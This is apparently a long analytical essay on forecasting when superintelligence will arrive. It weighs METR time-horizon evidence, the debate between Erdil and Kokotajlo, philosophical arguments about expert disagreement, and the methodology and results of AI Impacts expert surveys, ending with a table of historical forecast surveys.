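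The 80% figure is sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If one request in five were impossible as written, no agent could do better than 80% even on five-minute tasks. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, and he says its size doesn't change his conclusions much. An 80% success rate is also not a strict standard for work that nobody will check. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

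METR and *AI 2027* had both expected some gap, as Naam acknowledges. METR measures tasks by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, but an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. At that speed, the working week of about 40 hours that The Information reported for GPT-6 Astra would be about four hours for an expert. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the tasks that take up to that long, so at 50% success the speed of experts could explain most of the gap. At 80% success, it would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. This is a better defense of METR's measurements than of forecasts based on them, because an AI that replaces OpenAI's researchers has to replace experts.

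Other defenders of short timelines prefer to look at the pace of progress rather than at single tasks. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Progress can speed up even if each agent is reliable only on short tasks, because one researcher can run several agents and discard what fails. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

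The same report describes a survey in which OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but few would offer to give up that much of their team for a tool that failed at any task longer than 15 minutes. The staff also said that the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models still came mostly from people. One believed he was better than the AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

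Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, so his argument is weakest for the company where METR found the speedup. Anthropic has released less detail than OpenAI, and he complains that it made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report. OpenAI's next few reports should show whether he is right about growth. He would be wrong if the 80% length there began to double every four months. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He also writes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

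### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, was until recently one of the best-known defenders of late dates. In an earlier podcast, he expected AI that would drive substantial economic growth to take 30 to 35 years or more, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. His median for full automation is now 2040. The milestones aren't identical, but his expected dates have moved a decade or more closer.

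On 27 November 2026 Dwarkesh Patel published a conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo, who agreed on more than he had expected. He writes that they disagree mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts it at around 20%, and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

In the transcript Erdil is a little more cautious than that. He puts the chance of a "software-only singularity" in the next three years at 10–20%, and doesn't think the evidence justifies a higher figure. In this scenario, AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data, until perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Kokotajlo, whom Patel describes as expecting superintelligence next year, also starts with a more careful statement. He thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully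 automated in 2027, though it may take until 2028 or 2029, and that progress will probably then accelerate a lot.

Erdil has a reputation for forecasting late dates, and his median is 2040, but he still gives considerable probability to the next few years. Suppose his chance of an explosion within three years is 15%, the middle of his range, and that full automation would soon follow. That is 5 points a year until late 2029. To reach 50% by 2040, he needs another 35 points over the following eleven years, or about 3 a year. On these assumptions, he thinks full automation is more likely to come in any one of the next three years than in any single year of the 2030s.

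The two men's dates look more than a decade apart, but Kokotajlo's probability for the near term is only about three times Erdil's. They agreed that this isn't a huge difference, and that either way the world needs a plan and doesn't have one. A 15% chance of such an upheaval within three years would be alarming in any other field. Even people who doubt the explosion may not expect to wait long by historical standards. Noah Smith, the blogger who published Naam's September essay, is agnostic about the explosion but writes that "the AI of 2040 is going to look godlike" whether or not it happens.

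Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how much AI can speed up research without more chips. Erdil would lose his main reason for doubt if progress became several times faster on the same hardware. If AI took over the research and progress hardly accelerated, Kokotajlo would have been wrong about the most important step in his argument. The speedup at Anthropic doesn't settle the disagreement, because the company was also spending more. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speedup, and they left open how much was due to AI.

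## The case that the date cannot be known

Erdil and Kokotajlo have seen much the same evidence but still disagree about the next few years. No superintelligence has been built before, so neither has a track record of predicting when one will arrive. Disputes like this lead many people to conclude that nobody can know the date.

Some people argue that the date cannot be known because informed people disagree widely about when superintelligence will arrive and none of them has a track record on this question. They conclude that no narrow forecast deserves much confidence. The Future of Life Institute's "we simply don't know" is a popular version of the argument. If the argument is sound, it counts against both "superintelligence in 2027" and "not before 2060", but not against a forecast that spreads its probability over several decades.

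### How much informed people disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from people forecasting different things, since AGI could arrive long before it changes the economy. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that this explains only part of it. They reviewed the field for RAND, an American policy research organization. (Language models wrote most of the text, under the direction of four researchers who checked it.)

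According to the review, people with similar training, working in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In one tournament, specialists and superforecasters (generalists with strong records on short-range questions) still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI after debating them for months.

The closest thing to an official forecast is just as wide. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote *International AI Safety Report 2026* with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations. They think progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow or stop for lack of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research. In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, they say that the effects of AI depend on technical breakthroughs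 that nobody can predict.

Kapoor was one of the writers, and Narayanan and Hinton were senior advisers, so the range had to accommodate the views of people who disagree with one another. The range also dates from February, and METR's November report on Anthropic has since made acceleration look more likely.

The first premise is true, but disagreement doesn't show that everyone is equally ignorant. One camp may have read the evidence correctly. An outsider would normally check the experts' track records to find out which one.

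### When expert judgment can be trusted

Experts often deserve trust even when nobody has scored their predictions. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein asked when such trust is justified. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how professionals go wrong, and Klein had studied firefighters who made good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree but settled on the same two conditions. The expert's environment must be regular enough that present signs reliably indicate what will happen later, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

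Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. They had seen many sick babies, and the signs they noticed were real, though at first they couldn't say what those signs were. A trader guessing which stock will rise has plenty of practice but no such signs, because the price already reflects what the public knows.

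Long-range political forecasts fail the first condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked experts' forecasts for years and found them no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think the experts failed because the task is impossible. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been conceived as girls. It would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how.

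The arrival of superintelligence looks even harder to date. It will happen once, if at all, so nobody can practice on earlier arrivals. Someone who predicts 2050 must wait 24 years to find out whether she was right, and may change her mind long before then. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he had moved the date to 2040 by 1999, eleven years before his first prediction could be checked.

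AI researchers have real expertise, and they learn within days or weeks whether an experiment worked. Kahneman and Klein warn that this kind of success can make professionals overconfident about distant questions, where feedback on their failures is late, sparse and ambiguous. They also warn that people feel sure when their evidence is consistent, even if it is thin and repetitive. That is a risk with early dates that all rest on figures from Anthropic.

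The first of two replies is that the best-known timelines come from models, whereas Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition. They accept that a formula can beat both chance and human judges when the signs are weak, because it uses them consistently. But they say it needs a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change enough to make it obsolete. A model of progress toward superintelligence has no similar cases to draw on, and its central assumption is that AI will transform how people do AI research.

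The second reply is stronger. Parts of AI development are much more regular than politics. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train the leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, so a forecaster has a decent chance of predicting how much companies will use in 2029. But she can't look up how much it takes to build a superintelligence, or whether computing power is what is missing. METR's time horizon has the same problem, since nobody knows what length of task would be enough.

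### Weaknesses in the forecasting methods

Sarma and colleagues found that one team or one person typically produces an influential model for forecasting AGI, and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the results or check the code for errors. In a more mature field, rival teams would test one another's models. Small changes in a model's assumptions can also greatly change the date it predicts. One family of models, for example, starts from the computing power of the human brain, for which estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

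The tests forecasters use to measure progress also have problems. One widely used exam covers 57 subjects, and human experts score about 90% on it. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, after which the exam could hardly distinguish the best models. Some of the rise may not have been real progress. When researchers hid one answer option, GPT-4 guessed the missing text 57% of the time, which suggests it had seen exam questions during training.

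Forecasts of technology, unlike forecasts of the weather, can also change what they predict. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years, became a target for the whole industry, and Gordon Moore himself called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. A forecast of superintelligence by 2028 could attract money and bring the date forward, or frighten governments into pausing development and push it back.

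The review rates trends in computing power and investment as robust signals, and specific dates as weak ones. It also rates the general shift towards earlier dates highly, because surveys, prediction markets and models all moved the same way. This last rating seems too generous, given that the review also says forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them all into the same error. If one influential result moves the surveys, the markets and the models, their agreement adds little evidence beyond that result.

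Specific dates look fragile, as the AI Futures Project's revisions show. A one-year range around Kokotajlo's December 2025 median for an automated coder would not have included his own median in April.

### What disagreement does to an estimate

Suppose a reader finds three camps equally trustworthy. The first gives a 90% chance that superintelligence will arrive before 2040, the second gives 40%, and the third gives 10%. If she has no view of her own, she can take the average, which is about 47%. If she trusted one camp twice as much as each of the others, her answer would be between 38% and 58%, depending on the camp.

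She doesn't know when superintelligence will arrive, but 47% is still a definite opinion with consequences. A homeowner would worry about a 47% chance of flooding before 2040. It makes sense for her to average over camps rather than individual forecasters, because forecasters in the same camp often rely on the same evidence.

Her uncertainty should also shrink as the years pass. Suppose the camps put the chance of superintelligence arriving by the end of 2030 at 60%, 10% and 2%. They therefore give 40%, 90% and 98% to its not arriving by then. If it doesn't arrive, her confidence in the first camp should fall from a third to about 18%, and her estimate of the chance that it arrives before 2040 should fall from 47% to about 30%. The argument from disagreement is about what people can know today, and a few years of evidence could weaken it a lot.

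Philosophers disagree about whether the forecasters themselves should move towards one another. In 2007 Adam Elga argued that when two equally well-informed and capable people reach different answers, each should give both answers equal weight. In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. It would be odd for either to stay confident just because the answer is her own.

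Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose one gives a claim a probability of 80%, the other gives it 20%, and the evidence supports 20%. Splitting the difference moves both to 50%, so the person who reasoned well has to move as far as the one who reasoned badly. Kelly thinks the other person's opinion counts as evidence, but should be weighed together with the original evidence.

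Kelly's view may help a forecaster who has worked through the models and data and has good reason to think she read them correctly. It doesn't help an outsider who hasn't done that work, because she has no assessment of her own to keep.

Elga's view also applies to fewer disputes than it seems to. He allowed that opponents in a dispute such as the one over abortion disagree about so many related questions that neither has to consider the other equally reliable. Similarly, Kokotajlo and Narayanan disagree about how much automated research would speed up progress and whether the remaining human work would hold it back, so each can reasonably doubt the other's judgment on the date. Kokotajlo and Erdil have more in common. If they gave each other's views equal weight, then on Patel's figures of more than 50% and around 20% for an intelligence explosion before 2029, both would arrive at somewhat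 more than 35%.

### Why "we don't know" doesn't mean "not soon"

Accepting that nobody knows the date can make an early arrival seem more likely, though people often take it to mean that superintelligence is far away. Suppose someone is 90% sure that it will arrive between 2050 and 2060. If she accepts the argument that such a narrow forecast deserves no confidence, she has to move probability out of that decade, and some of it should go to the 2030s, which makes her more worried about the near future than she was before.

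The argument applies equally to confident skeptics and to people who announce superintelligence for next year. Narayanan has no track record on the economic effects he forecasts either. Someone who thinks a near date very unlikely needs evidence for this, such as Naam's figures on real research work, because other people's ignorance of the date doesn't make a near one unlikely.

Another objection is that some forecasters have track records. Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus has done well on questions that have been settled, and that groups of skilled generalists can match or beat experts when a question is clearly specified. The reply is that skill at short-range forecasts may not carry over to long-range ones, since predicting an AI's test score next year is quite different from predicting when AI will surpass everyone at everything.

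Even a good short-range forecaster can be wrong by years over a longer period. In 2025, AI progressed at about 65% of the pace that *AI 2027* predicted. At that rate, a year of predicted progress takes about six months longer than expected, which is a reasonable error, but ten years of predicted progress would take more than five years longer.

Still, a record on short questions is better than none. If one forecaster has predicted the last three years of AI progress well and another has been badly wrong each year, it would be silly to trust them equally about 2030. Such records can justify giving one camp more weight in the average, but not yet a forecast of a single year, and they become less useful the further ahead the date is. The argument is therefore stronger against forecasts for 2050 than against forecasts for 2027, which we will soon be able to check.

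### The insurance argument

Perhaps the date doesn't matter much for what we should do now. The Future of Life Institute compares AI safety research to home insurance. Homeowners buy insurance even though they don't expect a fire, because a non-negligible chance of one justifies a modest cost. Similarly, a person could support some safety research while thinking that superintelligence is probably a long way off.

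This is a good argument for doing something, but not for doing any particular amount. If a $300,000 house has a one in 1,000 chance of burning down each year, the expected loss is $300 a year. If the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is $30,000, and the owner should probably rewire the house instead of buying insurance. Insurers can tell these cases apart because they have records of many fires. Nobody has such records for superintelligence, so the uncertainty that makes its date hard to forecast also makes it hard to judge how much precaution is justified.

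We also can't just spend more to be safe. Sarma and colleagues point out that the argument, taken to extremes, could justify almost any amount of precaution. The money has other uses, and badly designed rules could burden small companies or block useful defenses. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for governments, which may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence.

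Some precautions, such as training government staff to test AI systems, are worth taking whatever the date, but others depend on it. Sarma and colleagues say that aggressive safety rules in the near term make sense only if AGI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes that it isn't. Someone who gives superintelligence a 2% chance by 2030 and someone who gives it 60% could easily agree to fund more safety research, but they would probably disagree about pausing AI development.

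The date also affects which precautions can work in time. The Future of Life Institute argues that some safety problems may take decades to solve, so researchers should start now. This is sensible advice if superintelligence is thirty years away, but two years would be too short to finish the research, and slowing AI development may be the only way to gain enough time.

One response is to decide in advance what evidence would justify stronger measures. The RAND review suggests that plans assuming a late date should be revised once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or has substantially automated more than half of AI research. This is better than arguing over a single year, but it works only if the warning leaves enough time to act. The review acknowledges that many of the preparations it recommends would not be ready on the shortest timelines.

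## How expert surveys are conducted

Someone who can't tell which forecaster to trust can ask thousands of researchers and combine their answers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, did this in October 2023. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2047 has become one of the most quoted dates in the debate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2025), reports this result and also gives a date of 2116 for a milestone that sounds almost the same. Both dates depend heavily on choices the organizers made.

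### From the mailing list to the answers

The organizers started with everyone who had published in 2022 in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* or at one of five conferences: NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which specialize in machine learning, and AAAI and IJCAI, which cover AI more broadly. This gave them about 21,800 names, and they found email addresses for 20,066.

AI Impacts then ran a trial, described in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), offering $50 to 1,003 people chosen at random and nothing to another 1,003. The people offered money replied much more often, so AI Impacts offered everyone $50 to complete the survey, which took about 16 minutes. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI's dangers would have little reason to reply more often than others. AI Impacts then sent at least four reminders.

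About 1,600 of the emails bounced. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. Among those who responded, 95% reached the end.

No respondent saw every question. Most questions went to a random subset of respondents, which kept the survey short and let the organizers test different wordings. Because the versions were assigned at random, a large difference between two groups' answers almost certainly comes from the questions and not from the people. Dividing the questions this way also means that any one question has far fewer than 2,778 answers. The 2047 date comes from 1,714 people's answers and the 2116 date from 774.

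### What the respondents were asked to date

The 2047 date is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They had to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine counts even if nobody buys it. They also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

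Müller and Bostrom had used the same name for a much easier milestone, and the two milestones are easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues quote the older wording when they report the 2023 results.

The 2116 date is for the full automation of labor (FAOL), "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". This question included the same instructions about juries and feasibility, but not the instruction to assume that science would continue undisrupted.

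Neither milestone is superintelligence. HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, including physical tasks such as wiring a house. An AI could therefore surpass every scientist and general before robots were good enough for HLMI. The organizers asked some people how soon after HLMI machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions", but a machine could qualify just by being vastly cheaper, and only 282 people answered.

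### Asking for a year or for a probability

The organizers asked about timing in two ways. Half the respondents got the "fixed-probabilities" version and said how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got the "fixed-years" version and gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person stayed with one version throughout the survey.

The first group's combined answers put the even chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, and the second group's put it 34 years away, in 2057. If people had settled views, the version of the question wouldn't matter. Someone who thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years should say "20 years" when asked how long until the chance reaches 50%, and "50%" when asked for the chance within 20 years.

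The same pattern appears in the raw answers, which Tom Adamczewski reanalyzed for AI Impacts in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). The group asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance gave a median answer of 20. The group asked for the probability within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their median didn't reach 50% until they were asked about 40 years.

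Nobody knows why this happens. Perhaps asking *when* the chance will reach 90% suggests that it eventually will, while asking how likely HLMI is within ten years makes it easy to write 0%. We also don't know which version is more accurate. The organizers gave both the same weight to arrive at 2047.

### From three answers to one date

Each respondent supplied three points, such as a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 23. To estimate each respondent's probabilities for other years, the organizers fitted a gamma distribution to those points. Gamma distributions start at zero and have a long tail to the right, so they suit events that could take a very long time. Two numbers determine the curve, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches. The organizers then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year and reported the year when the average reached 50% as the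 headline result.

Suppose there are only three respondents:

- Ana expects a 10% chance in 3 years, 50% in 10 and 90% in 23.
- Ben expects the same chances in 15, 50 and 115 years.
- Carla expects them in 30, 100 and 230 years.

The medians for Ana, Ben and Carla are 10, 50 and 100 years, so the median of their medians is 50. A gamma curve of shape 2 fits each person's estimates to within about one percentage point. It gives the chance of arrival within *t* years as 1 − (1 + *t*/θ)e^(−*t*/θ), where θ is about 6 years for Ana, 30 for Ben and 60 for Carla. These curves give the following averages.

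| Years from now | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 4% | 1% | 18% |
| 39 | 99% | 37% | 14% | 50% |
| 50 | 100% | 50% | 20% | 57% |
| 100 | 100% | 85% | 50% | 78% |

The combined forecast reaches 50% after 39 years, 11 years before the median of the three medians. Ana is almost certain the event will have happened by then, and the other two think it might have. None of the three gave a median close to 39 years.

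The two methods also react differently to extreme answers. If Carla had written "never", the combined date would have moved from 39 years to about 50, but the median of the medians would not have changed. With other invented answers, the combined date could be later than the median of the medians. In the real survey it was earlier, at least for the people who gave years. Their median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, while their combined curve reached 50% after 17.

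Grace and colleagues average probabilities instead of years. Averaging years would be simpler, but a few extreme answers would swamp the rest. Unlike Müller and Bostrom, they kept the people who answered "never" and entered that answer as 100 million years. This doesn't distort the averaged probabilities, but if they had averaged years, the mean answer for an even chance of full automation would have been 784,000 years.

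Adamczewski criticizes the fitting step. A gamma curve can match any two of a person's points but not always the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. He found very poor fits for more than 15% of the data he examined. But when he replaced the gamma curves with ones that passed through all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed. The choice of averaging method matters more. He uses the median probability for each year where the organizers used the mean, but says he has very little confidence that the median is better.

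Adamczewski also complains that the published charts give only an informal sense of how much people disagree. They show a few dozen individual forecasts picked at random, but they don't measure the range of opinion. They also show a narrow band around the average curve, which indicates only how precisely the organizers measured the average. A casual reader might mistake this band for the range of opinion, but it gets narrower when more people answer, even if they disagree just as much. When Adamczewski combined the HLMI and FAOL answers, he found that a quarter of the experts gave less than a 1% chance of complete automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

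### Why 2047 and 2116 are so far apart

The date for FAOL came out 69 years later than the date for HLMI, although it should be about the same or a little earlier. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. The definition of FAOL even seems slightly easier to satisfy, since its last part requires only that suitable machines "could be built". The dates were also far apart in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), they were still 56 years apart in the next one, from December 2024.

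The respondents to the two questions came from the same pool, so sampling can't explain a gap this large. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause but mention several possibilities.

One possible explanation is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue undisrupted. People answering the FAOL question might have allowed for wars or a ban on AI research. If this were the whole explanation, both dates could be right, and 2047 would apply only to a world without such disruptions. But the effect would have to be very large. The combined HLMI forecast reaches 80% by 2110, so to bring it down to 50%, people would have to see almost a 40% chance of a disruption bad enough to prevent full automation until then.

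Another possible explanation is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. This may have reminded them of obstacles that people answering the HLMI question overlooked, in which case 2116 is the more carefully considered date. Or it may have made them focus on one especially difficult job and overestimate how long everything would take. The most common category they named was computer and mathematical work, which is close to what most respondents do themselves. Since AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, it is doubtful that naming a difficult job made their forecasts more accurate.

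Respondents may also think that an occupation involves more than its tasks. Narayanan, for example, expects people to go on doing the hard-to-describe work between the tasks that AI takes over. Someone who agrees with him could give a later date for occupations without contradicting herself, if she took "every task" to mean only work that someone can specify. If most respondents read the questions this way, the two dates are forecasts of different things and we can't use one to correct the other.

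The last possibility is that the respondents took both questions to be about the same event and the wording changed their answers. In that case, we shouldn't put much trust in either date. A third wording might produce 2070 or 2150, and we couldn't tell from the survey which date was best.

In another part of the survey, respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their area of AI had covered since they joined it. An area that had covered half the distance in ten years would need another ten at the same speed. The median of these projections was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This somewhat favors the earlier date, because the projections rely on progress researchers have seen for themselves. But HLMI requires every area to reach human level, and the slowest could take much longer than a typical one.

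The respondents also disagreed more about full automation than about HLMI. For both 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group who thought full automation by that year was almost impossible and another who thought it almost certain. So 2116 is roughly the year when the two groups' estimates average out to 50%, and few respondents may themselves put the chance by then near 50%.

His solution is to combine the answers to both questions, which gives a 20% chance of complete automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This is better than choosing one answer if the two questions are about the same event, but if they aren't, the combined dates don't apply to either event. Of seven articles he found that reported either date, six gave only the date for HLMI, 2047, which gives readers a misleading idea of what the researchers said.

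### Criticisms and the organizers' replies

Critics say that people who care about advanced AI are more likely to answer a survey about it. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that few people could have known what the questions would be when they decided to take part. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, and almost everyone else finished it. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts can't have been a majority.

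The organizers also looked up 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. The share working in industry was only 61% as large among respondents as among nonrespondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply than average. Citations made no significant difference to the dates people gave for HLMI, but people with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected it 11 years sooner than the rest. They were 84% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, and made up about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question and gave their region, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the 2047 estimate only about a year earlier.

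These checks make a large bias less likely, but they can't rule it out. Someone who ignored the email because she finds such forecasts silly may otherwise look just like someone who answered, and 85% of recipients didn't answer. Grace accepts that such bias is hard to eliminate, and suggests paying some researchers much more than $50 to see whether their answers differ.

The shortage of respondents from industry could matter more. According to Portfolio, the organizers of the December 2024 survey thought they had probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences used to find respondents. These researchers see new models before anyone else. If they agree with the heads of their companies, including more of them would make the survey's forecast earlier.

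A second criticism is that people who build AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting it. Grace and colleagues agree that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", but reply that researchers know the technology well and that the average of many poor guesses can still be quite accurate. Grace adds that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of a large, well-informed group are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

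Averaging cancels errors when some people guess too high and others too low, but it can't remove an error they share, however many people respond. The survey shows that respondents share some errors. More than 800 people answered each version of the HLMI question, yet the two averages were 17 years apart, so at least one of them must be badly off. In 2018, Wiblin and Harris reported in *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn’t a great guide* that Grace considered such guesses only weak evidence.

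The answers may also be hasty. Respondents had about a quarter of an hour for questions about the future of AI. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which used an almost identical questionnaire, respondents were told to "just give us your current best guesses". In 2023 the organizers threw out 555 answers, about 3% of those on timing, because they gave something a lower chance of having happened by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible. The finding that 7.6% of respondents had thought a great deal about the timing helps to show that enthusiasts didn't take over the survey, but it also means that most respondents were giving dates for something they hadn't studied closely.

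Grace doesn't reply to this criticism separately, but she says the organizers asked test respondents to think aloud while answering and changed questions that people misunderstood. This makes confusion less likely but doesn't give anyone more time to think. The organizers could find out whether time matters by paying a random group to spend a day on the HLMI question and comparing that group's dates with everyone else's.

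### Panels that give reasons and keep score

Some researchers survey a smaller group using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study of AI's risks in which 272 experts did this over three rounds in late 2025. If an expert has misread a question or overlooked an obvious obstacle, another expert's explanation may alert her to it. The AI Impacts respondents did not see one another's explanations. However, the final answers in a Delphi study are less independent, because one persuasive but mistaken argument can move the whole group.

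The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute questions the same people repeatedly, so it can see whether individuals have changed their minds, and it also asks them why. AI Impacts instead draws a new list of authors for each survey, so a change in its forecast date could come partly from different people answering.

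According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, the institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public for numerical forecasts, then measures their accuracy over time. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event occurred, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.64. One good score could be luck, but a forecaster who keeps scoring well over dozens of questions probably has some skill.

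AI Impacts weights everyone's curve equally, whether the person has followed the subject for years or is new to it. If forecasters were scored, an analyst could give the better ones more weight. But a panel can score only settled questions, so for now the weights would have to come from forecasts of the next year or two. Nobody can score an answer about 2047 for another two decades unless HLMI arrives first.

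## What the surveys have found

In AI Impacts' first survey of AI researchers, in 2016, the combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061. In the fourth survey, from December 2024, that date was 2042. Portfolio points out that the expected wait fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Eight of those years passed between the surveys, and the other 19 came from the forecast date moving earlier.

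The table also includes older and rival surveys. Müller and Bostrom collected the results of several earlier polls, including one by the AI researcher Donald Michie. Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported the 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress*. For the AI Impacts surveys, the number of answers counts everyone included in the results, though only some had to give a date for HLMI.

| Fieldwork | Respondents | Answers | Milestone | 50% date |
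|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972, Michie | British and American computer scientists in or near the field | 67 | Computers with adult human intelligence | None; 18% expected it within 20 years |
| 2006, AI@50 | People at a Dartmouth College conference on AI's fiftieth anniversary | 123 | Machines that simulate every aspect of human intelligence | None; 81% said more than 50 years or never |
| 2009, AGI conference | People at a conference on AGI | 21 | Passing a Turing test; doing Nobel-level research | 2040; 2045 |
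| 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom | People at a conference on machine intelligence | 35 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom | Two conference groups, a Greek AI association and highly cited authors | 170 | A machine that does most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016, AI Impacts | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | HLMI: machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
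| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | Researchers at the same two conferences | 296 | Machines that can together do almost all economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| 2022, AI Impacts | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | HLMI, as in 2016 | 2059 or 2060 |
| 2023, AI Impacts | Authors at five conferences and in one journal | 2,778 | HLMI, as in 2016 | 2047 |
| 2024, AI Impacts | Authors at the same five conferences and in the same journal | 1,580 | HLMI, as in 2016 | 2042 |

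The first five rows don't form a trend, because the organizers kept changing the milestone and the group surveyed. In 2006, 41% of those who voted at Dartmouth said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said this would take more than fifty years. Three years later, people at a conference on AGI gave machines an even chance of doing Nobel-level research by 2045. AI didn't improve nearly enough in three years to explain the difference. Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a harder test, and people who go to a conference on AGI tend to think AGI can be built.

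Enthusiasts also had a large influence on Müller and Bostrom's result. Of the 170 answers, 72 came from people at two AGI conferences. The response rate was 65% in that group, compared with 29% among the highly cited authors and 10% in the Greek association. The AGI group's median was 2040, the same as the median for all respondents, while the other three groups' medians were 2048, 2050 and 2050. If the four groups had counted equally, the date would have been around 2047.

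AI Impacts asked a broader group about a much harder milestone, so the jump from 2040 in that poll to 2061 in AI Impacts' first survey doesn't show that researchers lost confidence.

### Why the dates moved

The date from AI Impacts' surveys hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. The only sign of a shift to later dates comes from 49 people who answered in 2016 and whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed again in 2019. Their combined date for HLMI went from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant. Researchers new to the 2019 survey gave dates similar to those from 2016.

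The answers from those 49 people are still interesting because the other surveys compare different people each time. Zhang and colleagues believed theirs was the first AI forecast to go back to the same respondents. They also found that researchers in 2019 expected many narrower milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. So researchers could be impressed by recent progress without expecting the final milestone any sooner.

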